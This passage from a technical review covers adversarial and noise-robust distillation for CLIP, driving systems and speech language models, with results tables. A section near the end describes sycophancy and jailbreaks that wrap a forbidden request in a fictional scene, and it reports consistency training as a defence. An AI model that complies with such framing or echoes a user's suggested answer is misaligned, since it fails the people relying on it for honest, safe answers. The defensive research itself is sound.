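Another advantage of leaving text out of the attack is that the attack doesn't depend on one phrase. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of six kinds of animal to reduce their match with "A photo of a {label}", then compared the altered pictures with richer descriptions of the animals. By one measure, only 64.8% of the altered pictures matched these descriptions less well than their clean versions did, and by another, only 28.6%. An encoder trained on such attacks may learn to resist changes that matter only for one phrase.

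### Moving the encoder into a larger model

LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Its developers trained it on embeddings from the original CLIP. Because FARE's student produces nearly the same embeddings, a developer can replace the original encoder with the student without changing the rest of LLaVA.

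Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, made this swap with several encoders that they had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. Their own method, DAFT, keeps the clean teacher and adds the caption as a second target. If $z$ is the embedding of the attacked picture, $t^+$ that of its caption and $t^-$ that of the most similar wrong caption in the batch, the loss is

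$$\max\big(\cos(z,t^-)-\cos(z,t^+)+0.2,\ 0\big)+0.5\,\|g_0(x)-z\|^2.$$

The first term is zero once the right caption matches better than the wrong one by at least 0.2. Training used ten-step attacks of up to 4/255. The caption scores below use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question scores are percentages averaged over four collections.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
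|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA (class labels) | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 21.3 |
| FARE (clean teacher) | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 23.6 |
| DAFT (clean teacher and captions) | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 |

After the swap, LLaVA answers many questions correctly under attacks that reduce the original model's accuracy to almost zero. Most of DAFT's gain comes from the clean teacher. Using captions alone gave scores of 30.1 for captioning and 24.2% for question answering at 2/255, well below those for the teacher alone. Using captions along with the teacher raised the teacher-only scores by only 2.3 and 1.1 points, respectively.

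### How much protection the clean target gives

Xing and colleagues' results are less favourable to FARE. They trained a smaller CLIP with two-step attacks of 1/255, using ImageNet for the earlier methods and a million captioned pictures from the web for their own, AdvFLYP. Their method continues CLIP's original training, in which each picture has to match its own caption better than the others in the batch, but with attacked pictures. These are averages over the 14 collections:

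| Training | Clean pictures | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| AdvFLYP, captions only | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with output matching | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| AdvFLYP with feature matching | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| AdvFLYP with both | 55.84% | 37.74% |

FARE lost the least accuracy on clean pictures but gained much less protection than TeCoA. In the DAFT comparison, FARE did better than TeCoA on both measures. The two studies used different encoder sizes, training pictures and training attack strengths, so it's unclear which difference reversed the ranking on protection. The training pictures probably contributed, because TeCoA depends on class labels and COCO has labels for far fewer kinds of object than ImageNet.

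The bottom rows show what each of two extra targets contributes. Feature matching added 3.2 points on clean pictures and almost nothing under attack, whereas output matching added 2.5 points under attack and subtracted 0.4 on clean pictures. Both pull the student's response to an attacked picture towards its own response to the clean one and towards the frozen encoder's response to the same attacked picture, so neither is strictly clean-to-noisy training. The frozen encoder can still be a useful guide because the attack is designed against the student and may affect the frozen encoder less.

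Protection also weakens quickly when attacks exceed the limit used in training. Against AutoAttack, the accuracy of the full version of AdvFLYP fell from 37.74% at 1/255 to 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255.

### Text encoders and typing errors

Image generators and search programs use CLIP's text encoder, which an attacker can mislead with a typo. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the encoder with the same loss as FARE, but limited the number of characters the attacker could insert, delete or replace instead of limiting pixel changes.

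Characters don't have gradients, so the LEAF method searches by trial. It picks 50 random positions in the sentence, puts a space in each in turn, and keeps the position where the embedding moves furthest from the teacher's. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of Charmer, a more thorough attack. In a short comparison on a small encoder, training with LEAF gave 59.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 60.2% for Charmer.

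The main experiment used 80,000 captions and single-character changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues combined the new text encoder with FARE's image encoder and tested them on ImageNet and on AG News, a task of sorting news texts by topic.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet: clean | Attack of 2/255 | AG News: clean | One character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
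| FARE | Original | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each encoder protects only its own kind of input, so a system that takes both pictures and text needs both encoders. The two were trained separately, and an attacker who changes a picture and its text together might still fool the system. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test that case.

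Other programs can reuse the text encoder, just as they can the image encoder. In a search for pictures by description, the original encoders ranked the right picture first 49.1% of the time, but only 30.7% after two characters were changed. With both robust encoders, the rate fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also put LEAF encoders into the image generator Stable Diffusion XL without retraining it, and its pictures matched the intended captions better when the text contained harmful typing errors.

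### Whether protection against noise helps against attacks

By definition, a model that withstands the worst change within a limit also withstands every random change within it. This helps little in practice because most random damage exceeds that limit. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 moves about 94% of the values in an image by more than 2/255, and the training formula doesn't cover those changes.

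The linear score also suggests that training on noise should help against attacks only if the noise is heavy. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and equal weights, an attack of 8/255 shifts the score almost nine times as far as noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 typically does.

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2019), in *Noise as a Resource for Learning in Knowledge Distillation*, tested this with a method they call Soft Randomization. It is clean-to-noisy training with Gaussian noise, using both correct labels and soft targets. The researchers compared it with noise augmentation and attacked both with PGD at a limit of 8/255. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where the same network trained without noise scored 93.95% on clean pictures:

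| Noise in training | Method | Clean | 20-step attack | 1,000-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Noise augmentation | 92.14% | 0.38% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | Soft Randomization | 92.57% | 15.56% | 1.91% |
| 0.2 | Noise augmentation | 83.41% | 12.19% | 9.68% |
| 0.2 | Soft Randomization | 84.07% | 24.14% | 15.98% |
| 0.5 | Noise augmentation | 68.39% | 22.34% | 20.79% |
| 0.5 | Soft Randomization | 68.95% | 23.54% | 21.79% |

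Noise augmentation alone gave substantial protection only when the noise was heavy enough to lower accuracy on clean pictures by 10 to 25 points. The teacher helped most at the middle noise level, and on photographs of house numbers it raised accuracy under the longest attack from 17.40% to 34.48%. Some of the benefit may come from the teacher's size, since it had three times as many parameters as the student.

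Arani and colleagues argue that the protection is genuine because accuracy falls to zero, as it should, when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. With the lightest noise, however, most of the gain disappeared when the attack ran for longer, so in that case the teacher seems mainly to have made harmful changes harder to find. The method also reduced the share of correctly classified pictures that stayed correct in fog, from 89.3% without noise to 55.9% at a noise level of 0.2.

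*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) doesn't settle the question, because it uses "adversarial" to mean training on ordinary blur and noise, not deliberate attacks. It found that training on either one did not protect against the other.

Random training works better on text than on images. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their encoder on random typing errors, its accuracy on AG News under attack rose by 9.9 points, more than half the 18.7 points gained by searching for the worst of 50 errors. This is probably because a 50-character sentence has only thousands of possible one-character changes, so a random one will often be close to the worst, whereas an image's 150,528 pixel values can be moved up or down in $2^{150528}$ ways.

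### A driving system trained on both kinds of damage

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, trained one system on attacks and natural faults together. A self-driving car combines its camera views into an overhead map of its surroundings. RESBev is an add-on that repairs the internal features of this map. It predicts the current features from those of the previous moment and the car's motion, then uses attention to add information from the damaged current view that fits the prediction. Training pushes both the prediction and the repaired result to match the features that the same system computes from the clean current view.

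Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on two attacks (PGD and a single-step version), fog, excessive brightness and lost camera frames. They then tested it on five new kinds of damage: another attack, snow, failed cameras, noise and darkness. The score is the overlap between the predicted and actual vehicle areas, as a percentage of the two areas combined. Each pair of numbers gives the average score without and with RESBev.

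| Base system | Clean, without RESBev | Damage used in training | Damage not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.0 → 29.0 | 9.2 → 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 15.5 → 32.8 | 16.0 → 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 16.1 → 31.6 | 14.0 → 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 23.4 → 38.8 | 24.6 → 39.5 |

RESBev worked as well on unfamiliar damage as on familiar damage, unlike the image networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise and tested on another. This is probably because RESBev makes a prediction from the previous frame without using the current camera images, so damage to those images can't affect the prediction. With the prediction alone, LSS scored 26.7 and BEVFormer 35.5, achieving about 80 to 90% of the full improvement. The previous frame need not be clean. When every frame in a run of 50 had the same damage, the scores for LSS fell by no more than 2% in relative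 terms.

These results don't show that training on natural faults protects against attacks, because the training set contained both. Showing that would require training only on fog, brightness and lost frames, then testing on attacks. The attacks also may not have taken RESBev into account. With RESBev attached, LSS scored higher under PGD (31.5) than in fog (28.4), which would be surprising if the attack had been designed to defeat the complete system. An attacker who knows about RESBev could also target the prediction.

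### The cost on clean inputs

The most common complaint about adversarial training is that it makes models worse at ordinary tasks. DAFT lowered CLIP's average accuracy on clean images from 76.4% to 57.4% across 11 datasets. When LLaVA used the DAFT encoder, its score on questions about text in images fell from 45.3% to 25.2%.

Some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs is hard to avoid, as a simplified version of an argument by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) shows. Suppose a classifier has one strong clue, worth +1 or -1, that is right 90% of the time, and 10,000 faint clues that each point the right way by only 0.02 on average, with random variation of standard deviation 1. The mean of the faint clues is right 97.7% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on them. But an attacker who can move every clue by 0.04 can reverse their average direction, so that their mean is right only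 2.3% of the time. The same attack hardly changes the strong clue. A classifier that has to withstand the attack should therefore use the strong clue, even though this limits its accuracy to 90%.

A clean teacher that relies on faint clues can then pull the student the wrong way. *MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a small CLIP with two larger teachers. An attack-trained teacher sets the targets for attacked pictures, and the original CLIP sets those for clean ones. The balance between the two losses had a dramatic effect, shown here for attacks of 2/255 on ImageNet:

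| Weight of attack-trained teacher to clean teacher | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-trained teacher only | 61.96% | 34.56% |
| 6 to 1 | 63.88% | 34.42% |
| 4 to 1 | 68.72% | 21.84% |
| 2 to 1 | 71.26% | 16.18% |
| 1 to 1 | 72.14% | 11.54% |

With equal weights, the clean teacher added 10 points on clean pictures but removed two thirds of the protection. Li, Dong and colleagues prefer to set the weights separately for each picture, according to how confident each teacher is. This gave 63.48% on clean pictures and 34.78% on attacked ones, about the same as a fixed ratio of 6 to 1. In their abstract, they claim a gain of 4.32 points under attack for this student, but their full results show an increase from 49.00% to 49.34% at 1/255. The real gain is about 1.6 points on clean pictures, without reducing protection.

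Defenders of adversarial training can reply that the cost depends on how much protection a developer wants. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, FARE trained at 1/255 lost only 2.6 points on clean pictures. Whether a given loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a defence costs $a$ points on clean inputs and gains $b$ on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

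$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For DAFT and attacks of 2/255, $a$ is 19.0 and $b$ is 38.9, so the share of attacked inputs would have to exceed 33%. For the full version of AdvFLYP at 1/255, the threshold is 14%. Few systems face attacks that often. But the calculation weights all errors equally, and an attacker will strike when an error does the most damage. A filter for illegal pictures may need the protection even if only one upload in a thousand is an attack.

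Xie and colleagues' remedy for speech recognisers is a classifier that sends clean inputs to the original model. This is riskier for image encoders under deliberate attack, because the attacker can try to fool the classifier too.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Another objection is that adversarial training assumes no change within the limit affects the right answer. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues drew attention to excessive invariance, in which a model that has learned to ignore small changes also ignores some that alter the right answer.

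The problem appears in the loss that FARE and LEAF share when an attacker can turn two clean inputs with different right answers into the same damaged one, like the smudge that could be a 3 or an 8. If the teacher's embeddings for the two clean inputs are a distance $D$ apart, the student's single embedding for the damaged input must be at least $D/2$ from one of them. If the student settles halfway, its embedding no longer favors either answer.

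Small changes to text often change its meaning. "A photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car" differ by one character, so an encoder trained to resist any one-character change learns to treat "car" as a damaged "cat". Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore forbade changes that create new English words. Without this rule, training with the strongest attacks lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%, because CLIP compares the pictures with class names processed by the text encoder. With the rule, accuracy was 72.6%, and protection against typing errors improved about as much as without it. They also avoided attacks that replace whole words, citing a study in which 56.5% of such attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

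Pictures are safer at the limits used here. At a limit of 2/255, two pictures can share a damaged version only if no pixel value differs by more than 4/255, and photographs of different objects are almost never that close. The risk grows with the limit and is greater in tasks where the answer depends on a faint difference, such as looking for a pale shadow on an X-ray.

Measuring accuracy under attack can't reveal excessive invariance, because the right answer is assumed to stay the same. To detect it, a developer would have to collect pairs of inputs that differ only slightly but have different right answers, and count how often the model gives both inputs the same answer.

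## Language models that read wrong or incomplete transcripts

In many voice systems, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a language model reads the text and acts on it. The language model never receives the recording, so it can't distinguish words that were clear in the recording from words the recogniser guessed.

Suppose somebody says "Remind me not to pay the plumber before Friday".

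- If the recogniser substitutes "five" for "Friday", the deadline moves from the end of the week to this afternoon.
- If it drops "not", the system reminds the speaker to make the very payment they wanted to put off.
- If the system acts before the sentence ends, it has only "Remind me not to pay the plumber", which means never paying him at all.

All three texts are ordinary English requests with no sign of a mistake. The word error rate doesn't show which mistakes change the meaning, because it counts a dropped "not" the same as a dropped "the".

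### How many errors a language model tolerates

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, systematically varied the amount of noise in three tasks: summarising meetings, answering questions about court hearings and interviews, and labelling single utterances by function, such as question or agreement. A text-to-speech program read the true transcripts aloud in one voice. The researchers then added simulated echo and office noise at five levels, from 10 to -10 dB, and transcribed everything with a small version of Whisper. This gave seven transcripts of each conversation, including the true one, with average error rates from 0 to about 90%.

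Four language models did the tasks without special training. For each one, Shapira and colleagues looked for the lowest word error rate at which its score was significantly below its score on the true transcripts:

| Task and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preference of a judge model | 20% | 7% | 25% | 30% |
| Questions, approximate match | 34% | 30% | 5% | 21% |
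| Questions, exact match | 29% | 27% | 3% | 4% |
| Utterance labels, macro-F1 | 56% | 62% | 71% | 44% |

With Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, summaries got worse at lower error rates than answers did. With the other two models, answers got worse first, and one wrong word in 25 or 30 was enough to reduce the number of exact answers. These two models also answered the most questions correctly overall, so their scores had further to fall. The models did poorly at labelling utterances even with true transcripts, and the margins of error were wide, so the high thresholds for that task don't show that the models were robust. A small test can detect only a large drop, so errors below any of these thresholds may still do some harm.

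The scores reported by Shapira and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's summaries deteriorated more steeply than the other models' as the error rate rose. Shapira and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o-mini writes better summaries than the other models at low error rates and worse ones at high error rates, but the scores can't support this because the judge compared each model's summaries only with other summaries by the same model.

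### Which errors matter most

To find out which words matter, the researchers repaired one class of words at a time, using the true transcript, and ran the tasks again. They scored each repair by the improvement it brought for the number of errors it removed:

$$\frac{(s_{\text{repaired}}-s_{\text{noisy}})/s_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{WER}_{\text{noisy}}-\mathrm{WER}_{\text{repaired}}}},$$

where $s$ is the task score, and they averaged the result over the noise levels.

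Repairing the names of people, places and organisations scored highest for all four models in question answering and for three of the four in summarisation. When GPT-4o-mini answered questions, repairing names scored 0.31, compared with 0.21 for nouns, 0.09 for verbs and 0.07 for adverbs. This may be partly because the answers in this test are short spans copied from the conversation. If the answer is a name and the recogniser has misspelled it, a model that copies the misspelled name gets the answer wrong.

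In utterance labelling, by contrast, repairing function words such as "the" and "or" helped both Llama models most, while repairing names made their labels slightly worse.

One transcript can be much more useful than another with the same error rate. In the noisiest condition, repairing all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs lowered the error rate from about 90% to 40%. GPT-4o-mini summarized these repaired transcripts much better than unrepaired transcripts with about the same error rate.

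The experiment doesn't compare substituted words with dropped ones. Balagopalan and colleagues made that comparison in 2020 for a program that detects Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech, and found that dropped words hurt its performance the most. That program relied partly on sentence structure, so the result may not apply to a voice assistant. An average over a class of words can also be a poor guide to a single word. Most errors in function words are harmless, but "not" is a function word, and dropping it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

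### Correcting the transcript or training on the errors

The most direct remedy is to correct the transcript before the language model reads it. Shapira and colleagues' repairs show how much a perfect corrector could help, but a real one doesn't have the true transcript. It can fix "pay the plumer" and probably "pay the number", but nothing in "Remind me to pay the plumber before Friday" shows that it needs correcting, even if it's wrong. Some correctors therefore read several of the recogniser's candidate transcripts, which can reveal uncertainty between two versions.

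Another remedy is to train the language model on faulty transcripts, so that it learns which mistakes the recogniser tends to make. The developer then has to choose which transcript the teacher model reads when it produces the target responses. Using the true transcript gives the response the speaker wanted, while using the faulty one gives a response that fits the text the student receives.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, compared these targets directly while building a speech model called TextPro-SLM. Its recogniser, a retrained Whisper, passes on the transcript together with an embedding of the speaker's prosody, meaning how the words sounded. The language model that reads both is a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the teacher is the original Qwen2.5. The loss is

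$$L=\alpha L_{\text{KL}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{CE}}.$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ is the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions for each word of the answer, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy on the words of the target answer. Each cell below gives accuracy on two sets of spoken multiple-choice questions, MMSU and OpenBookQA. Every student received machine transcripts at test time.

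| Student reads | Teacher reads | Cross-entropy only | Equal mixture | KL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True transcript | True transcript | 67.1 / 82.9 | 63.0 / 80.9 | 66.5 / 82.2 |
| Machine transcript | Machine transcript | **68.0 / 84.4** | 66.5 / 81.5 | 63.0 / 79.8 |
| Machine transcript | True transcript | 67.6 / 82.4 | 65.0 / 81.1 | 63.7 / 81.1 |

The best student learned from a teacher that had read the same machine transcripts as the student. Among students that read machine transcripts, learning from a teacher that read the true transcripts gave better results only with pure KL, by 0.7 and 1.3 points. Even with pure KL, a student that had never trained on a machine transcript did better than students with either kind of teacher. Cui and colleagues didn't run the fourth combination, in which the student reads the true transcript and the teacher reads the machine one.

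The differences are small. The best student leads the student with a clean teacher by two points, which is nine of the 455 questions in the spoken version of OpenBookQA.

The experiment was also a weak test of the clean teacher, because the recogniser's transcripts of the training questions were probably almost perfect. The questions were synthetic speech in a clear voice, and some had already been used to train the recogniser. If the transcripts were that accurate, the models in all three rows were trained on nearly the same text. The paper gives no error rate for these questions. The recogniser got 1.96% of words wrong on recorded audiobooks and 12.89% on a harder mixture of recordings.

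Heavier noise could favour either teacher. If the recogniser misspells a name, the clean teacher shows the student how to understand the request despite the misspelling. But if it drops "not", the clean teacher rewards the student for answering a request that isn't in its input, and the student can only learn to guess. Repeating the experiment with Shapira and colleagues' noisy transcripts would show which effect is larger.

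Distillation clearly helped. TextPro-SLM averaged 82.5% on six sets of spoken questions, but 69.9% when Cui and colleagues trained it only on tasks such as recognising emotions and accents. The original Qwen2.5, reading the true text, scored 83.2%, 0.7 points above TextPro-SLM. The same kind of distillation on text alone raised Qwen2.5 to 85.0%, which widens the gap to 2.5 points.

### When the student hears speech and the teacher reads text

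A speech language model takes in the recording as embeddings instead of a transcript. Developers usually build one by adding an audio encoder to a finished text model and training it further. The resulting model tends to give worse answers than the original text model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, measured two parts of this loss separately by asking the same questions in writing and aloud. On VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, the text model Qwen2.5 scored 82.81. Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech model built on it, scored 78.60 on written questions and 75.08 on spoken ones. The first drop is forgetting, since the input is still text. The second comes from the change to speech. Some models lose far more when the questions are spoken. LLaMA-Omni, for example, scored 74.26 on written questions and 37.51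 on spoken ones.

Clean-to-noisy training suits this problem well. The teacher gets the written question as the clean input, and the student gets the spoken question in place of a damaged input. A clearly spoken question contains the same words as the written one, so the student can recover nearly all the information in the teacher's input.

Wang and colleagues turned written questions into synthetic speech and trained Qwen2.5-Omni on the text model's answers to the written versions. The full loss adds a KL term to the cross-entropy on those answers:

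$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(\hat y;Q_a)+\lambda\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid Q_t)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid Q_a)\big),$$

where $Q_t$ and $Q_a$ are the written and spoken question, $\hat y$ is the teacher's answer and $\tau$ is the temperature. They used about 45,000 spoken questions.

Training on the answers supplied with the dataset lowered the spoken score from 75.08 to 71.25, while training on the teacher's answers raised it to 75.66. Adding the KL term raised it by only another 0.10. The best result, 77.19, came from combining the teacher's answers to spoken questions with about 22,000 written questions, without the KL term. As in Cui and colleagues' experiment, training on the teacher's written answers was enough, and also matching its probabilities for other words added little.

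### Letting the student write the answer

A student model that trains on a teacher model's answers always continues the teacher's text during training, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer during training while the teacher scores each token (a word or piece of a word).

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, applied this to Qwen3-Omni. The student hears the question $S$ and writes an answer. For each token $y_t$, the text model that reads the written question $T$ gives a reward of

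$$A(y_t)=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid T,y_{<t})-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid S,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities from teacher and student and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the student writes a word to which it gave 50% and the teacher gave 1%, the reward is $\ln(0.01/0.5)=-3.9$, and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gave it 90%, the reward is $+0.59$. Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the reward is minus the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher.

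Half of the loss uses this reward, and the other half uses the same reward but has the student read the written question. Cao and colleagues trained on 27,847 questions in synthetic speech, after discarding any that a speech recogniser transcribed with an error rate above 5%. They froze the audio encoder and updated only the language model.

| Test | Text model, written questions | Qwen3-Omni, spoken | After X-OPD, spoken |
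|---|---|---|---|
| BIG Bench Audio (logic) | 97.72 | 85.67 | 93.41 |
| Audio MultiChallenge (conversation) | 29.31 | 23.57 | 28.14 |
| VoiceBench | 91.00 | 89.22 | 89.29 |

On average, the spoken scores were 11.29% below the text model's before training and 3.43% below afterwards.

More than half of this improvement didn't require training on speech. When Cao and colleagues trained only on written questions, the average shortfall on spoken ones fell to 6.91%. Much of what the speech model lacked was therefore ability it had lost as a language model, which training on text could restore. Training only on spoken questions reduced the shortfall to 5.08%. A much larger teacher did worse than the one of matching size, leaving a shortfall of 5.55%.

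Ordinary training on the same questions made the model worse. The shortfall grew to 22.76% with the supplied answers and to 19.62% with the text model's answers. The second figure conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results, in which a text model's answers improved a similar student model. The two teams used different questions and settings, so offline distillation doesn't necessarily fail. Cao and colleagues' comparison may partly reflect settings that suited X-OPD better than the other methods.

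*CORD* (2026) presents a method that needs no separate teacher. A model answers a spoken question, and the same model, given the question in writing, scores the answer. The loss is the reverse KL divergence at each token, with extra weight on the 20 tokens where the two distributions differ most. The method needs this weighting because the distributions hardly differ at most tokens. In one test, four fifths of the tokens had a divergence below 0.23. The large differences were mostly at words such as "therefore" and at the letter of the chosen answer.

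CORD also gives more weight to early tokens, on the grounds that early mistakes spread. The evidence for this is weak, since the correlation between a token's position and its divergence was only -0.139.

A second part of the method rewards whole answers. A judge model scores the answer to the spoken question 1 if it agrees with the answer to the written question and 0 if it doesn't. The reward measures consistency, so repeating a mistake in the answer to the written question also scores 1.

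### How much of the gap closed

The published percentages are hard to compare, because each depends on the score that serves as the ceiling:

| Method and student | Ceiling | Gap before | Gap after | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-Omni | Its own written score before training | 3.52 points | 1.41 points | 60% |
| Teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-Omni | The text model's score | 7.73 points | 5.62 points | 27% |
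| X-OPD, Qwen3-Omni | The text model's score | 11.29% | 3.43% | 70% |
| CORD, Qwen2-Audio | Its own written score before training | 15.25 points | 8.90 points | 42% |
| CORD, Step-Audio 2 mini | Its own written score before training | 10.86 points | 6.00 points | 45% |

The first two rows describe the same experiment. A third calculation, comparing the trained model's spoken score with its own improved written score of 79.86, gives a reduction of only 24%.

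About four fifths of CORD's average improvement on Qwen2-Audio came from one set of school mathematics problems, on which accuracy rose from 20.73% to 36.20%. Ordinary training on answers raised it to 33.68%. CORD's advantage was clearer on Step-Audio 2 mini, where a forward KL baseline reduced the average gap only to 9.72 points.

Closing the gap on the input side doesn't guarantee good spoken replies. Step-Audio 2 mini's accuracy on spoken mathematics questions fell from 75.32% to 32.45% when it had to produce speech as well as text (Tan, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*).

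### Acting before the sentence ends

TextPro-SLM starts transcribing only when the speaker has finished. Live translators can't wait that long, and voice assistants respond faster if they begin early. To train a system that starts early, developers could use a teacher model that has read the whole sentence. The student model would lack the later words, but unlike most missing input, these will arrive if it waits.

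The student can't learn from the teacher when to wait, because the teacher never has to. After "Remind me not to pay the plumber", the teacher's input shows whether a date follows. Under forward KL, the best possible student reproduces the teacher's distribution averaged over the possible endings, with some probability for each. This is useful if the system holds back when the distribution is spread out, but harmful if it acts on the most likely ending.

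Few experiments directly test how language models handle wrong or incomplete transcripts. Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, gave text encoders one more word at a time and required an output after each. Performance dropped most for BERT, an encoder that normally reads whole sentences. Training on shortened sentences, a form of noise augmentation without a teacher model, reduced the drop, as did delaying the output by a word or two.

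In *Future-Guided Incremental Transformer for Simultaneous Translation*, Zhang, Feng and Li (2021) did train a student translator with a teacher that had the complete sentence. The student translated Chinese or German into English while the sentence was still arriving, and it translated better than a standard system that always stays a fixed number of words behind. German often leaves the verb until last, so a student can gain from learning which verbs tend to follow a given beginning. Both studies used correct written text, but an assistant would face unfinished sentences and recognition errors together.

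### Typing errors

Typing errors are easier to correct than speech recognition errors because they are easier to spot. A typo usually produces a string that isn't a word, such as "plumebr", whereas a speech recogniser mostly writes real words, even when it is wrong.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word recogniser in front of a BERT model that judged whether film reviews were positive. An attacker who could change one character in each review cut the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the word recogniser restored it to 75%. The word recogniser worked better than an ordinary spell checker or adversarial training. Typos that form another word, such as "now" for "not", are still as hard to detect as a speech recogniser's mistakes.

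### Prompts with irrelevant additions

Text added to a prompt can also mislead a model. If a user follows a question with "I think the answer is B", many language models become more likely to choose B, a tendency called sycophancy. A jailbreak surrounds a forbidden request with text, such as a fictional scene, that gets the model to comply.

The remedy is clean-to-noisy training with the model as its own teacher. The original model $p_0$ answers the clean prompt $x$, and the student learns to give the same answer $y$ to the prompt with the addition, $x'$:

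$$-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x',y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

Because $x'$ contains all of $x$, the student can in principle match the teacher perfectly by ignoring what was added. But no student can recover a "not" that the recogniser dropped.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way against one kind of misleading hint. The training reduced biased reasoning by 86% on tasks outside the training set, and by an average of 37% for kinds of bias it had not included.

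In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this loss with one that trains the model to have the same internal activations for the shared part of the prompt, with or without the addition. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both losses reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching the answers worked better against jailbreaks.

The student also learns to repeat the original model's mistakes on the clean prompt. Developers have to decide which additions are irrelevant. A model should ignore "I think the answer is B" when answering an exam question, but if it is trained too broadly to ignore what users add, it could also ignore "I'm allergic to nuts" when writing a recipe.

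## Audio-language models trained to answer through loud noise

Loud noise over a recording can hide the answer to a question, whereas a misleading sentence added to a prompt leaves the question intact. *RSA-Bench* (2026) tested audio-language models in four realistic noisy environments and found that the performance of most fell steeply as the scene became more complex. Luo and colleagues developed EchoDistill for this problem. In this method, a student model answers questions about noisy recordings, and a frozen copy of the same model receives the clean recordings and scores every token of the student's answers.

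### Training on the student's own answers

Like X-OPD and CORD, EchoDistill uses on-policy distillation. If a student model is trained only on a teacher's text, one early mistake can put it in a situation that never came up in training, which leads to more mistakes.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took a remedy from imitation learning, in which a learner acts and an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. The student writes an answer $y$ to the input $x$, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position:

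$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac1{|y|}\sum_n\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\Big].$$

Training holds the student's written answer fixed and adjusts only the student's probabilities at each position, which keeps training stable and saves computation. The student has to write passable answers from the start, or the teacher has nothing useful to correct. Agarwal and colleagues tested students of 77 to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. Learning from their own answers improved the students 2.1 times as much on summaries as earlier distillation methods did, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

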